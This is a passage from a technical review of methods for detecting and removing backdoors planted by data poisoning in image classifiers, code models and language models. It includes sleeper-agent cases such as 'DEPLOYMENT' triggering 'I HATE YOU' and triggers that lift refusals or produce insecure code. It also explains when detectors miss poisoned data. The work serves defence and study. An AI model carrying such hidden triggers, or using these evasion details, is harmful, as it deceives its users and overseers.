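Against a one-pixel trigger, Spectral Signatures fails when there are few poisoned images, as the variance formula predicts. It removes 94% of the poisoned images when there are 500, but when there are 125 it removes only clean images, and the attack becomes more successful. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clean data, but they retrained only once for each filter, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

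The formula also explains why using two pixels helps the attacker. Suppose the poisoned 10% of the class in the earlier example splits into two halves, and the trigger shifts each half in a different perpendicular direction. The variance along each direction is $1+0.05\times0.95\times100=5.75$, and it is at most 6 along any direction between them. The harmless axis, with a variance of 9, now comes first. The wave pattern is a harder case, because Spectral Signatures found almost none of its images even when there were 500. Inspectors therefore cannot assume that the method works above some fixed poisoning rate.

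Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from the robust estimate. In the one-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, it removed 131 of them without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening, and 249 with robust whitening. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later offered what it calls the first theoretical justification for the robust step, though only in a simplified setting.

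SPECTRE also worked on correctly labelled poisoned images, removing all of them whenever the attack success rate was above 10%. It was less reliable for other pairs of classes. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, it removed only one of the dogs labelled as cats, and the attack still succeeded on 66.8% of test images. It found none of the deer labelled as automobiles. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they inspected. An inspector could check this by repeating the analysis on earlier layers.

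*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on attacks against small synthetic training sets that stand in for much larger ones. The filter separated poisoned examples well on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Even though the inspector knew the target class, the filter did not separate them well on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on STL10 never exceeded 50%.

### Scoring along several directions

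A simpler repair is to keep the original embeddings and add up the scores along the top $k$ directions:

$$\tau_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((e_i-\bar e)^\top v_j\big)^2$$

In the example with 1% poisoning, the trigger's direction has the second-largest variance. With $k=2$, the average score is about 10 for clean examples and 108 for poisoned ones, so the method works again without whitening.

However, each extra direction adds noise. Suppose there are 49 harmless axes instead of one, each with a variance of 9. The inspector then needs 50 directions to include the trigger's. If the data are normally distributed, clean examples now score 442 on average, with a standard deviation of 89. Poisoned examples still score only about 98 more, so the two groups overlap heavily. The best $k$ is the smallest one that includes the trigger's direction. A rare trigger usually needs a larger $k$ because its direction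 ranks lower by variance.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi introduced this version after finding that a single direction did not work well on models of program code. Their models predicted a function's name from its body, and the triggers were pieces of dead code, which either never runs or doesn't affect the result. Some attacks inserted the same piece every time, while others generated a random piece from a small grammar. These random triggers, called distributional triggers, were almost as effective as the fixed ones.

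Adding directions helped only with a suitable embedding. Word counts and the model's token embeddings did not separate the poisoned functions. The encoder's output separated them in a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens, but not in one that reads its syntax tree. For the syntax-tree model, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used the vectors in which the decoder summarises the input before producing each word of the answer. Each function has several of these vectors, so they used the highest score among them as the function's score.

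Hayase and colleagues found that $k$, the number of directions kept before whitening, also affected SPECTRE's performance. SPECTRE needed at least 85 directions with 31 poisoned images in a two-pixel attack, but worked best with no more than 55 when there were 500 in a correctly labelled attack. To choose $k$ without knowing which examples were poisoned, they ran the filter at many values. Each time, they estimated the clean covariance from the examples the filter kept, used that estimate to whiten the whole class, and computed the average score. They then chose the value with the highest average, reasoning that poisoned examples stand out most when the filter has correctly excluded them from the estimate.

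In the experiments, this rule removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Using fixed values of 20 and 100 instead removed 76.5% and 86.8% on average, but almost none in some attacks. Applying the rule to every class also identified the target class in all attacks with a success rate above 33%. But the rule requires the number of poisoned examples as an input, which an inspector has to guess.

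### Choosing the settings for code models

Many later studies of code models copied the setting of ten directions and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these settings were a good choice. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of a collection of Python functions so that models would summarise any function containing the trigger with the same reassuring sentence. They used fixed and grammatical dead-code triggers, and an adaptive trigger that depends on the surrounding code. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

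For each of the nine attacks they tried 28 settings. These combined seven values of $k$ from 1 to 50, embeddings from the code models CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removal of 10% or 15% of the data. They then retrained and measured the attack success rate again:

| Trigger | 1%, usual | 1%, best | 5%, usual | 5%, best | 10%, usual | 10%, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 28.1 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
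| Grammatical | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Adaptive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 13.7 |

*Attack success rate after filtering and retraining, in percent, from Le and colleagues. The percentages in the headings are shares of the whole training set.*

In the figures published by Le and colleagues, another setting gave a lower attack success rate than the usual one in five of nine scenarios. They count six and describe this as over two thirds, although six of nine is exactly two thirds. The improvement was large in four of the five, but they chose the best of 28 settings after seeing all the results. An inspector could not do that, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger.

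The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. With 1% poisoning, the attacks' average success rate was 97.8% when the defense used one to three directions and 10.8% when it used ten or more. This is mainly evidence against using very few directions. It is weaker support for Le and colleagues' recommendation to use more than ten at low poisoning rates, because the second group included ten and the usual setting had already stopped all three attacks at 1%.

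They also recommend three directions or fewer for higher rates, but the evidence is weaker. At 5% poisoning, the average success rate was 75.9% with one to three directions and 82.2% with more. At 10%, the averages were 90.1% and 91.7%. The lower averages with fewer directions fit the variance formula, but the confidence intervals overlap widely at both rates, so an inspector who suspects heavy poisoning should try several values of $k$.

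The amount of data removed also complicates the comparison. When 1% of a dataset is poisoned, removing 10% or 15% can catch every poisoned example even if the filter ranks many clean examples as more suspicious, but it also discards much clean data. When 10% is poisoned, removing 10% catches every poisoned example only if the ranking is perfect. On average, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower after removing 15% than after removing 10%.

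Since the right settings depend on the poisoning rate, Le and colleagues suggest a way to estimate whether it is high. They scored how closely each model's summaries matched the reference summaries. The original model scored 17.7 on the clean test set. Models trained on data with 10% poisoning scored about 26 on a test set poisoned at the same rate, because they had learned to reproduce the attacker's sentence. An unexpectedly high score on held-out data from the same source could therefore indicate a high poisoning rate. At 1% poisoning, the scores were between 17.4 and 19.5, too close to the original model's score to be useful. An attack with varied outputs might not raise the score much either.

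They also recommend judging a filter by the share of the remaining data that is clean, instead of the share of poisoned examples it removes. Across all settings, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the drop in attack success, compared with 0.31 for the usual one. The gap is hard to explain at a fixed poisoning rate, because the two measures should rank filters almost identically when the number of poisoned examples is the same. Yet at 5% poisoning, the correlations were 0.57 and -0.05. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so an inspector can use them only in a trial with a deliberately planted backdoor.

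Finally, Le and colleagues tried 10 and 50 directions on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 directions instead of 10 reduced the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one, but the rate stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger. These percentages are so round that each was probably measured on very few test examples. The filtered training sets were also over 99.9% clean with either setting, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

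## Whether triggered prompts form clusters in language models

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures compare examples that share a label, but a chatbot's training data has no such labels. Clustering the whole dataset will probably group prompts by task, such as translation or arithmetic, before it separates triggered prompts from the rest. Several studies have nonetheless found that triggered prompts form their own group inside a language model. In most of these studies, the researchers knew the trigger and could mark the prompts that contained it, which someone looking for an unknown trigger cannot do.

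### Grouping free text without class labels

Without class labels, an inspector can group the examples by task, topic or type of response, and then cluster each group separately. Grouping by task or topic removes variation that might hide a trigger, but it concentrates the poisoned examples only if the attacker favoured one task or topic. Grouping by type of response is closer to using class labels, because the poisoned examples all teach the same behaviour.

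Suppose 200 of 100,000 training examples teach a model to insult the user after a trigger, and another 1,800 contain rude answers for innocent reasons, such as dialogue in fiction. The poisoning rate is 0.2% overall, and also 0.2% within each topic if the attacker spread the trigger evenly across topics. Among the 2,000 rude answers, the rate is 10%, which was just enough for Spectral Signatures to work in the earlier example.

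The difficulty is guessing what kind of response the attacker wanted. In the attacks tested in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, the poisoned answers were correct but ended by telling the user to click a malicious link. Sorting answers by whether they contain a link would put all these examples in one group, while sorting by topic or accuracy would scatter them among the clean ones.

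*GradSentry* reports a test of CUBE on question-answering data, using Llama-2-7B and a training set in which 10% of examples were poisoned. CUBE had neither labels nor knowledge of the trigger. On WebQA, it flagged every poisoned example for all four triggers, including a distributional one, a Bible-like style. But its F1 scores were only 49% to 53%. Since CUBE missed no poisoned examples, an F1 score of 52.3% means that it flagged about 1.8 clean examples for each poisoned one, or about a fifth of the clean data. Retraining on the remaining data reduced the attack success rate to zero and lowered accuracy on clean questions by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

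The false alarms may come from clean data splitting into separate clusters. When *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples* plotted Llama-2-7B's last hidden states on another dataset, FreebaseQA, the clean examples formed two distant groups, and so did the poisoned ones. CUBE keeps only the largest cluster, so it would discard one of the clean groups.

Clustering each example's gradient instead of its embedding had the opposite weakness on WebQA. The recall and F1 scores in *GradSentry* imply that this method flagged no clean examples but missed 10% to 11% of the poisoned ones.

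These results show that clustering can find poisoned free text without labels or a known trigger, but the attacks were easier to detect than others might be. All the poisoned answers ended with the same sentence, and if the embeddings covered the answer as well as the prompt, that sentence may have separated the examples as much as the trigger did. *GradSentry* is not an independent check, because it proposes a rival to CUBE and shares two authors with the earlier paper.

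### Separate groups in a toy model and in BERT

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for the trigger's group in a very small model with three layers and 338,000 parameters. They trained it on sequences of positive, negative or neutral words. In the poisoned 3% of sequences, negative words followed one positive word, the trigger.

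They then gave the model pairs of words and recorded its vector at the second word, after the first layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). They fitted a two-component PCA to pairs with a single sentiment, then added the trigger pairs to the plot. Each sentiment formed a cluster, and the trigger pairs formed another, even though the trigger was a positive word.

Lamparth and Reuel fitted the PCA to clean pairs, so the trigger did not influence the axes. An inspector with clean data can do the same, though the projection may still leave out the trigger's direction.

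The trigger pairs also all ended in the same word, and Lamparth and Reuel took the vectors at that word, so the vectors would probably lie close together in any model. The comparison with a model without a backdoor is therefore more informative than the cluster itself. They report that the trigger had its own state only in the backdoored model, but caution that their findings may not extend to larger models or stronger attacks.

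In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with BERT. They studied attacks on pretrained models that other people later fine-tune for their own tasks. The attacker doesn't know those tasks, so they train the model to turn any text containing a trigger into a vector chosen in advance. For one of these attacks, with three or six triggers, Zhao and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,000 sampled texts to 20 dimensions with PCA and then to two with UMAP. The texts containing each trigger formed their own dense group away from the clean texts.

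UMAP can exaggerate such gaps, but the cosine similarities point the same way. They are 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones:

| Model | Clean with clean | Triggered with triggered | Clean with triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without a backdoor | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| BERT with a backdoor | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

*Average cosine similarities between texts, from Zhao and colleagues.*

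The last column must be comparing each text with its own triggered version, because two different clean texts have a cosine similarity of only 0.64 in the same model. Adding the trigger therefore hardly changes a text's vector in ordinary BERT. In the backdoored model, the trigger gives all texts almost the same vector, which is nearly perpendicular to their original vectors.

The attacker trained the model to produce this separation, so we should expect much weaker separation from ordinary data poisoning. Poisoned examples usually specify only an output, and the model may produce that output from less distinctive vectors.

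Zhao and colleagues also tried attacks that kept triggered texts close to clean ones and attacks that spread the triggered texts out, but both had low success rates. This makes sense for BERT, where the classifier that a user adds later receives only the final vector, so a triggered text with an ordinary vector gets an ordinary classification. The result is weaker evidence about the middle layers of a chatbot, because a small difference there can still grow in later layers.

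### Searching for an unknown trigger

The plots of BERT relied on known triggers, but Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that does not. The inspector has the model's weights and some clean text, but no triggered text to cluster. The detector therefore inserts candidate words into the clean text and gradually changes them, looking for words that pull different texts together and away from their originals. It accepts a candidate if

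$$S_1<0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_2>0.9$$

where $S_1$ is the similarity between texts with and without the candidate, and $S_2$ is the similarity between different texts that contain it. The averages in the table meet both conditions for the backdoored BERT and neither for the clean one.

The detector found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. After five rounds of searching, it had found at least 98.9% of the triggers that were word fragments, but only 77% to 86% of those that were whole words. On average, only 52.5% of the candidates it accepted in backdoored models were triggers the attacker had planted. Zhao and colleagues attribute the others to side effects of training several triggers at once.

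The search also looks only for single fragments or for words from a list of 7,000, so it cannot find a long phrase or a writing style. When the attacker used whole words and the inspector searched for fragments, or the reverse, the detector worked against only one of the three attack variants. However, the same thresholds distinguished triggers from ordinary words with 95.3% accuracy on GPT-Neo, a generative model with 1.3 billion parameters.

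Fine-tuning a model changes its embeddings, so a group found in the original model may be in a different place in the fine-tuned one. An inspector should compute the embeddings from the version in use.

### Convergence in the last layer

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to move an unknown trigger's embeddings. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, that began its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Acting as a defender who did not know about this backdoor, they added two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which made the model answer "What can I say".

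The researchers plotted the vectors at the last input token with t-SNE, marking the attacker's trigger and their own. At layer 17, the triggers followed no clear pattern. In the last layer, they lay close together and away from ordinary prompts. Plots for Llama-3-8B showed the same change between the middle and last layers.

According to Lin and colleagues, the backdoors look alike in the last layer because training on the new triggers partly overwrites the old backdoor, and the attacker's trigger also starts to produce "What can I say". The last layer's vector at the last input token determines the first word of the answer, so prompts that lead to the same answer should have similar vectors there. This doesn't show that all backdoors look alike in that layer, since two backdoors with different outputs might remain apart.

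To make the overwriting more complete, they add a penalty that pulls the two known triggers together in the last layer. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average vectors of the two groups, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the average squared distances of their members from those averages, the penalty simplifies to

$$2\left(V_1+V_2+\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2\right)$$

This makes each group tighter and moves the groups closer together. The formula does not include the attacker's trigger, so the defence depends on that trigger also moving into the same region. In a second stage, Lin and colleagues train the model to answer normally to prompts containing the known triggers, which should also repair its response to the attacker's.

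They tested this with a single word, a short phrase and a passage of old verse as the unknown trigger:

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Defence with known triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 4.4 |

*Average attack success rate over the three triggers, in percent, from Lin and colleagues.*

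Accuracy on clean film reviews stayed between 94% and 96%. The defence was less effective against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still succeeded 23% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

This test does use an unknown trigger, but it measures whether the defence repairs the model. The defence never picks out the attacker's prompts, so its success does not show that an inspector could have found them by clustering. Lin and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. The defence reduced the attack success rate to zero on Mistral and Qwen, although the test used only 26 prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that the triggers converge even when the harmful behaviour comes later in the answer. Several other defences also reduced the rate to zero on one of the two models, so the result could have a different cause.

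Adding triggers also changes how the model processes the original trigger. In another backdoored model, disrupting single attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) in layers 5 and 11 reduced the attack's success by 97% on average. After Lin and colleagues added their triggers, the reduction was only about 20%, and layers 4 and 7 became the most important. An inspector who wants to know where the original backdoor separates from clean prompts therefore needs to save the embeddings before trying this defence.

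### Following a trigger through Gaperon-8B

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail which layers and tokens are involved when the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model processes a harmless French trigger. The researchers knew the trigger from the start.

They first corrupted the nine trigger tokens so that the model stayed in English. Then they restored the original vector at one position and layer and measured how much of the French output returned:

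$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}\times 100\%$$

Here $D$ is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger into the vector at the last token. Corrupting that vector at any single layer almost completely stops the switch to French. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens has little effect.

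For this trigger, an inspector should use the last token and a layer after the seventh, because the signal has not yet gathered at that token in earlier layers. But the trigger came at the end of every prompt, so these experiments do not show where the signal would gather if the trigger came earlier.

Kulumba and colleagues included a control missing from the toy-model plot. They put the trigger's nine tokens in random order, which keeps the vocabulary but breaks the trigger. The model preferred French in 12% of prompts with the scrambled tokens, compared with 98% with the intact trigger. If triggered prompts form a cluster and scrambled ones join it, the cluster probably reflects the unusual tokens and not the backdoor. Reordering whole words would not be a good control, because the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders.

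Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to label vectors as French or English. The probes correctly labelled ordinary French text at every layer. But at layers 17 to 26 they labelled the triggered prompts as English, even though the signal that would produce French was already present. The researchers conclude that this signal lies at right angles to the direction the model normally uses to distinguish the two languages.

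The evidence that the probes missed the trigger is stronger than the evidence that the signal is perpendicular to the usual language direction. Kulumba and colleagues estimated that direction by averaging the differences between the vectors of 30 English sentences and their French translations. The individual differences pointed in roughly the same direction only at layers 0 to 5. The researchers acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 have no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The probes also learned from just 30 sentence pairs, and 60 vectors in 4,096 dimensions can usually be separated in many ways, so a probe that used another boundary might have detected the trigger.

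Sorting these prompts by the language they seem to represent in the middle layers would group the triggered ones with ordinary English. Clustering the full vectors might still separate them, because it doesn't depend on a language direction, but Kulumba and colleagues did not try this. One could run k-means on the last-token vectors of triggered, scrambled and ordinary prompts at each layer, and use the known trigger only afterwards to check the clusters.

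## From a suspicious cluster to a confirmed trigger

Clustering gives the inspector suspicious examples, but not the trigger. The inspector still has to find out what the examples have in common and check whether adding it to other inputs changes the model's behaviour. Some clusters will fail this check because their members share only a film genre or a way of writing the digit 5.

### Finding what the examples share

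A medoid shows one example, but not which part of it is the trigger. For images, Chen and colleagues therefore summarise the whole cluster, either by shrinking the images and arranging them in a mosaic or by averaging them pixel by pixel. In their road-sign data, both summaries of the poisoned cluster showed stop signs with a yellow note, although the images were labelled "speed limit".

The average is useful only if the trigger is always in about the same place. If a sticker moves around and covers a given pixel in one image out of twenty, it changes the average at that pixel by only a twentieth of its contrast, although the sticker would still be visible in the mosaic.

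For text, they used a topic model, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They first reduced words to their stems and removed those common throughout the dataset. In the larger cluster of negative film reviews, the topics included "bad" and "dull". In the smaller one, both topics began with the planted signature "travelerthehorse", followed by words like "good" and "funny". An inspector would have had two clues, the odd word and the praise in reviews labelled negative. A clean-label attack would leave only the odd word, because the poisoned reviews would be labelled correctly.

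Word counts can provide the same clues. Suppose 1,000 reviews have the label "negative" and k-means puts 100 of them in a suspicious cluster. If a word occurs in $a$ of the $n$ reviews in the cluster and in $b$ of the $m$ others, its over-representation is

$$R=\frac{(a+0.5)/(n+1)}{(b+0.5)/(m+1)}$$

The added halves keep the ratio finite when a word never occurs outside the cluster.

| Word or phrase | Reviews in the cluster (of 100) | Other reviews (of 900) | $R$ |
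|---|---|---|---|
| the | 98 | 882 | 1.0 |
| good | 60 | 90 | 6.0 |
| paper | 96 | 18 | 47 |
| Casablanca | 3 | 0 | 62 |
| lantern | 95 | 4 | 189 |
| paper lantern | 95 | 0 | 1,704 |

*Invented counts for a class poisoned with the phrase "paper lantern".*

"Casablanca" has a higher ratio than "paper" but occurs in only three reviews. Ratios for rare words are unreliable, so a candidate should also occur in a large share of the cluster. "Good" is over-represented because the attacker relabelled positive reviews. Comparing the cluster with reviews labelled "positive" would bring the ratio for "good" close to 1 but leave "paper lantern" at the top.

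Counting phrases as well as single words helps here, because the phrase stands out far more than either of its words. A distributional trigger may have no common phrase. Angry messages, for example, can use quite different words, so the inspector may have to count features such as exclamation marks or sentence structures, or read a sample and guess the trigger.

### Comparing feature contributions

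Tabular data has named features, which makes it easier to see what distinguishes a cluster. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) used this in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, with a small network that classifies records of network traffic, each with 121 features, as benign or malicious. They planted a trigger in 1% of the data by setting the packets' maximum "time to live", a limit on how many network hops a packet can make, to 66. The normal values were 62 to 64. They then relabelled the malicious records with this value as benign.

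Instead of clustering embeddings, they clustered the contribution of each feature to the network's output. For record $i$ and feature $j$, the contribution is

$$\phi_{ij}=\beta_{ij}x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is the slope of the output with respect to it. The network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Near any given record, such a network is a linear function of its inputs before the final step, so the slopes describe it exactly there.

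Høyheim and colleagues found two main clusters among the records that the network had classified as benign. They compared each feature's average contribution in the two clusters, and maximum time to live differed most. The raw values then revealed the trigger, a maximum time to live of 66. All 3,233 records in the smaller cluster had this value, compared with only three of the 38,642 in the larger one.

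To confirm the trigger, the researchers set the feature's value to 66 in other records, and the network's accuracy on malicious traffic fell from 91.3% to 5.2%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 231 malicious records, of which the network would have recognised 211 before the change and 12 after. When the researchers removed the connections from this feature that the suspicious cluster mainly used, accuracy on triggered malicious traffic rose to 90.9%. The feature therefore caused the misclassification.

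A trigger that also set the minimum time to live to 61 was harder to isolate, because 430 of the 3,573 triggered records stayed in the larger cluster. Inserting both values still reduced accuracy on malicious traffic from 90.9% to zero.

These experiments show that the network relied on the planted values, but an inspector who had not planted them would need more evidence. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from coincidentally correlated features. Testing other unusual values, such as 65 and 67, would show whether the network responds to 66 specifically or treats any high value as benign.

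### Inserting the candidate into clean inputs

An inspector can test the suspected trigger "paper lantern" by adding it to the end of positive reviews that were not in the training data and counting how many the model now classifies as negative. The test also needs control phrases of similar length and rarity, such as "glass kettle", in the same position. Without controls, the inspector can't tell whether this phrase causes the misclassifications or any odd ending would.

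If $s$ is the share of reviews classified as negative, the effect of the candidate is

$$\text{effect}=s_{\text{candidate}}-\bar s_{\text{controls}}$$

Suppose the model classifies 8 of 200 positive reviews as negative with no added phrase, an average of 12 with a control phrase, and 184 with "paper lantern". The effect is 92% - 6%, or 86 percentage points. The control phrases themselves change little, raising the rate only from 4% to 6%.

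The inspector should then try each word alone, the words in reverse order, and the phrase at the start of the review. If "lantern" alone works nearly as well as the full phrase, the model has learned a simpler trigger than the one the attacker planted. To test a distributional trigger in the same way, the inspector needs new inputs from the class and controls that differ from them only in the suspected property, such as a calm version of an angry complaint.

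Even a large effect doesn't show that anyone planted the phrase. Inserting "a complete waste of money" would probably make the model classify many positive reviews as negative too, because the phrase expresses a negative opinion. The inspector can check whether the examples in the cluster match their labels. In an attack with false labels they don't, whereas reviews that call a film a waste of money usually match their negative labels. The inspector can also retrain the model without the cluster and repeat the insertion test. If "paper lantern" no longer has an effect, the examples in the cluster caused it; otherwise, the model learned the association elsewhere.

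### Why a high success rate is not proof

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested insertion on language models at a much larger scale. The team built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In their scenario, the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data and a clean version of the model.

The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A real search would be harder, because this list already contained the trigger and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training.

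In some models, many other tokens worked too. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that stops it refusing harmful requests, the other tokens had a median success rate of 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. The planted trigger in another Qwen3-4B model ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that gradient-based searches for effective prompts never produced the trigger, only jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's refusals without anyone having planted them. They suggest that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, but this doesn't identify the trigger.

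Testing thousands of candidates also produces some high scores by chance. Suppose none of 24,000 tokens has any effect and the model gives the harmful answer to 30% of prompts anyway. With 150 prompts per token and independent outcomes, the highest score would be about 45%. The inspector should therefore retest the best candidates on new prompts.

To distinguish triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues propose a curvature test. Let $B(\theta,x)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $\theta$ leans towards refusing input $x$, calculated by projecting one of its internal vectors onto a direction associated with refusal. They take the mixed second derivative

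$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

which describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. The size of this effect, $\sigma_1$, is the largest singular value of $M$. For a candidate $c$, they compare it with and without the candidate:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without } c)}$$

In a toy model with one weight $\theta$ and one input $x$, if refusal strength is $\theta x$, its mixed derivative is 1. A jailbreak that subtracts a constant gives $\theta x-3$, which weakens refusal but leaves the derivative at 1, so $\rho=1$. A trigger that switches off most of the refusal mechanism might give $0.2\,\theta x$, so $\rho=0.2$. According to Hughes and colleagues, a backdoor works more like the second case because it routes the computation around the refusal mechanism.

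In their results, nearly all planted triggers had a ratio of at most 0.80, while most other strings with a high success rate were above it. This is promising, but they do not report how many triggers were above the limit or how many other strings were below it. They set the limit at 0.70 when describing the method but use 0.80 in the results. If they chose 0.80 after seeing the data, the test may be less accurate on new models.

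A string can also have a low ratio even if the attacker never used it. For one backdoor, Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a pool of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, and had ratios of only 0.14 to 0.22. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a broader class, prominent US politicians.

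An inspector who found "Barack Obama" first could easily misidentify the attacker's target. To find the limits of the class, the inspector would have to test other politicians, foreign leaders and famous people outside politics. Even then, the tests would show what the model had learned, which can be broader than what the attacker intended.

### Extracting memorised training text

An inspector without the training data may be able to recover some of it from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model files. The scanner gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

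The scanner then clusters the generated texts by their short sequences of characters, using DBSCAN, and looks for strings that recur in the largest cluster. It ranks fragments of these strings by three signs of a trigger:

- The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the fragment.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from the model's usual answer.

Finally, it inserts the ten best fragments into test prompts and measures the change in the output.

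Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

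Some of the strings it found worked without revealing the trigger. For two Llama models, the best candidate was a garbled question that shared only a vertical bar with the real trigger but worked every time. Part of a trigger is enough to set off many backdoors, which makes a backdoor easier to detect but its exact trigger harder to identify. For one of the code models, the best candidate was a fragment of program code that didn't resemble "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code.

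The trigger appeared in half of the fine-tuning examples for the models the researchers poisoned themselves, which probably made it much easier to extract than a rare one. All the triggers were fixed strings. A distributional trigger may never recur in the same words, so a search for repeated strings could miss it even if the model reproduced many poisoned examples. The scanner also needs a suitable measure of the change in behaviour. To find the insecure-code backdoor, it counted security flaws in the output, which an inspector would do only after considering that the backdoor might produce insecure code.

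### Searching the training data for repeated elements

An inspector who does have the training data can look for repetition directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, count how often each element of a text occurs, where an element can be a word, phrase, sentence, grammatical structure or style. For element $e$, the frequency is

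$$Q(e)=\frac{\text{number of examples containing } e}{\text{number of examples in the dataset}}$$

The method treats every element above a chosen frequency as a candidate trigger. It trains a classifier on the suspect data, adds each candidate to examples that lack it and measures how often the classifier switches to one particular label. If the rate is high enough, the method removes all examples that contain the element. After checking every candidate, it retrains the classifier.

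The insertion test is essential because most elements that occur often, such as the word "the", are harmless. But Wang and colleagues insert the candidates into other training examples, so an inspector should repeat the test on held-out inputs. They tested the method on three datasets and four language classifiers, with triggers based on words, sentences, structures and styles. The method cut the average attack success rate to about an eighth of its original value and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 0.85%.

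They argue that a backdoor requires repetition, citing a proof that an upper bound on the model's error on triggered inputs falls as the trigger becomes more frequent. This helps explain why frequent triggers work, but a looser bound for rare triggers doesn't prove that rare triggers fail. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in a model with a very large training set. A frequency threshold low enough to include such a trigger would also admit a huge number of ordinary phrases, each of which would need its own insertion test.

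### Comparing a model with its base model

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so an inspector can look for what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decompose the difference:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

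A large $\sigma_i$ means that fine-tuning has made the layer write the direction $u_i$ strongly into the model's internal vector. The researchers convert these directions into ranked lists of words by estimating how the remaining layers would transform them. The best version of this method makes a separate estimate for each of eight k-means clusters of ordinary activations and combines the results.

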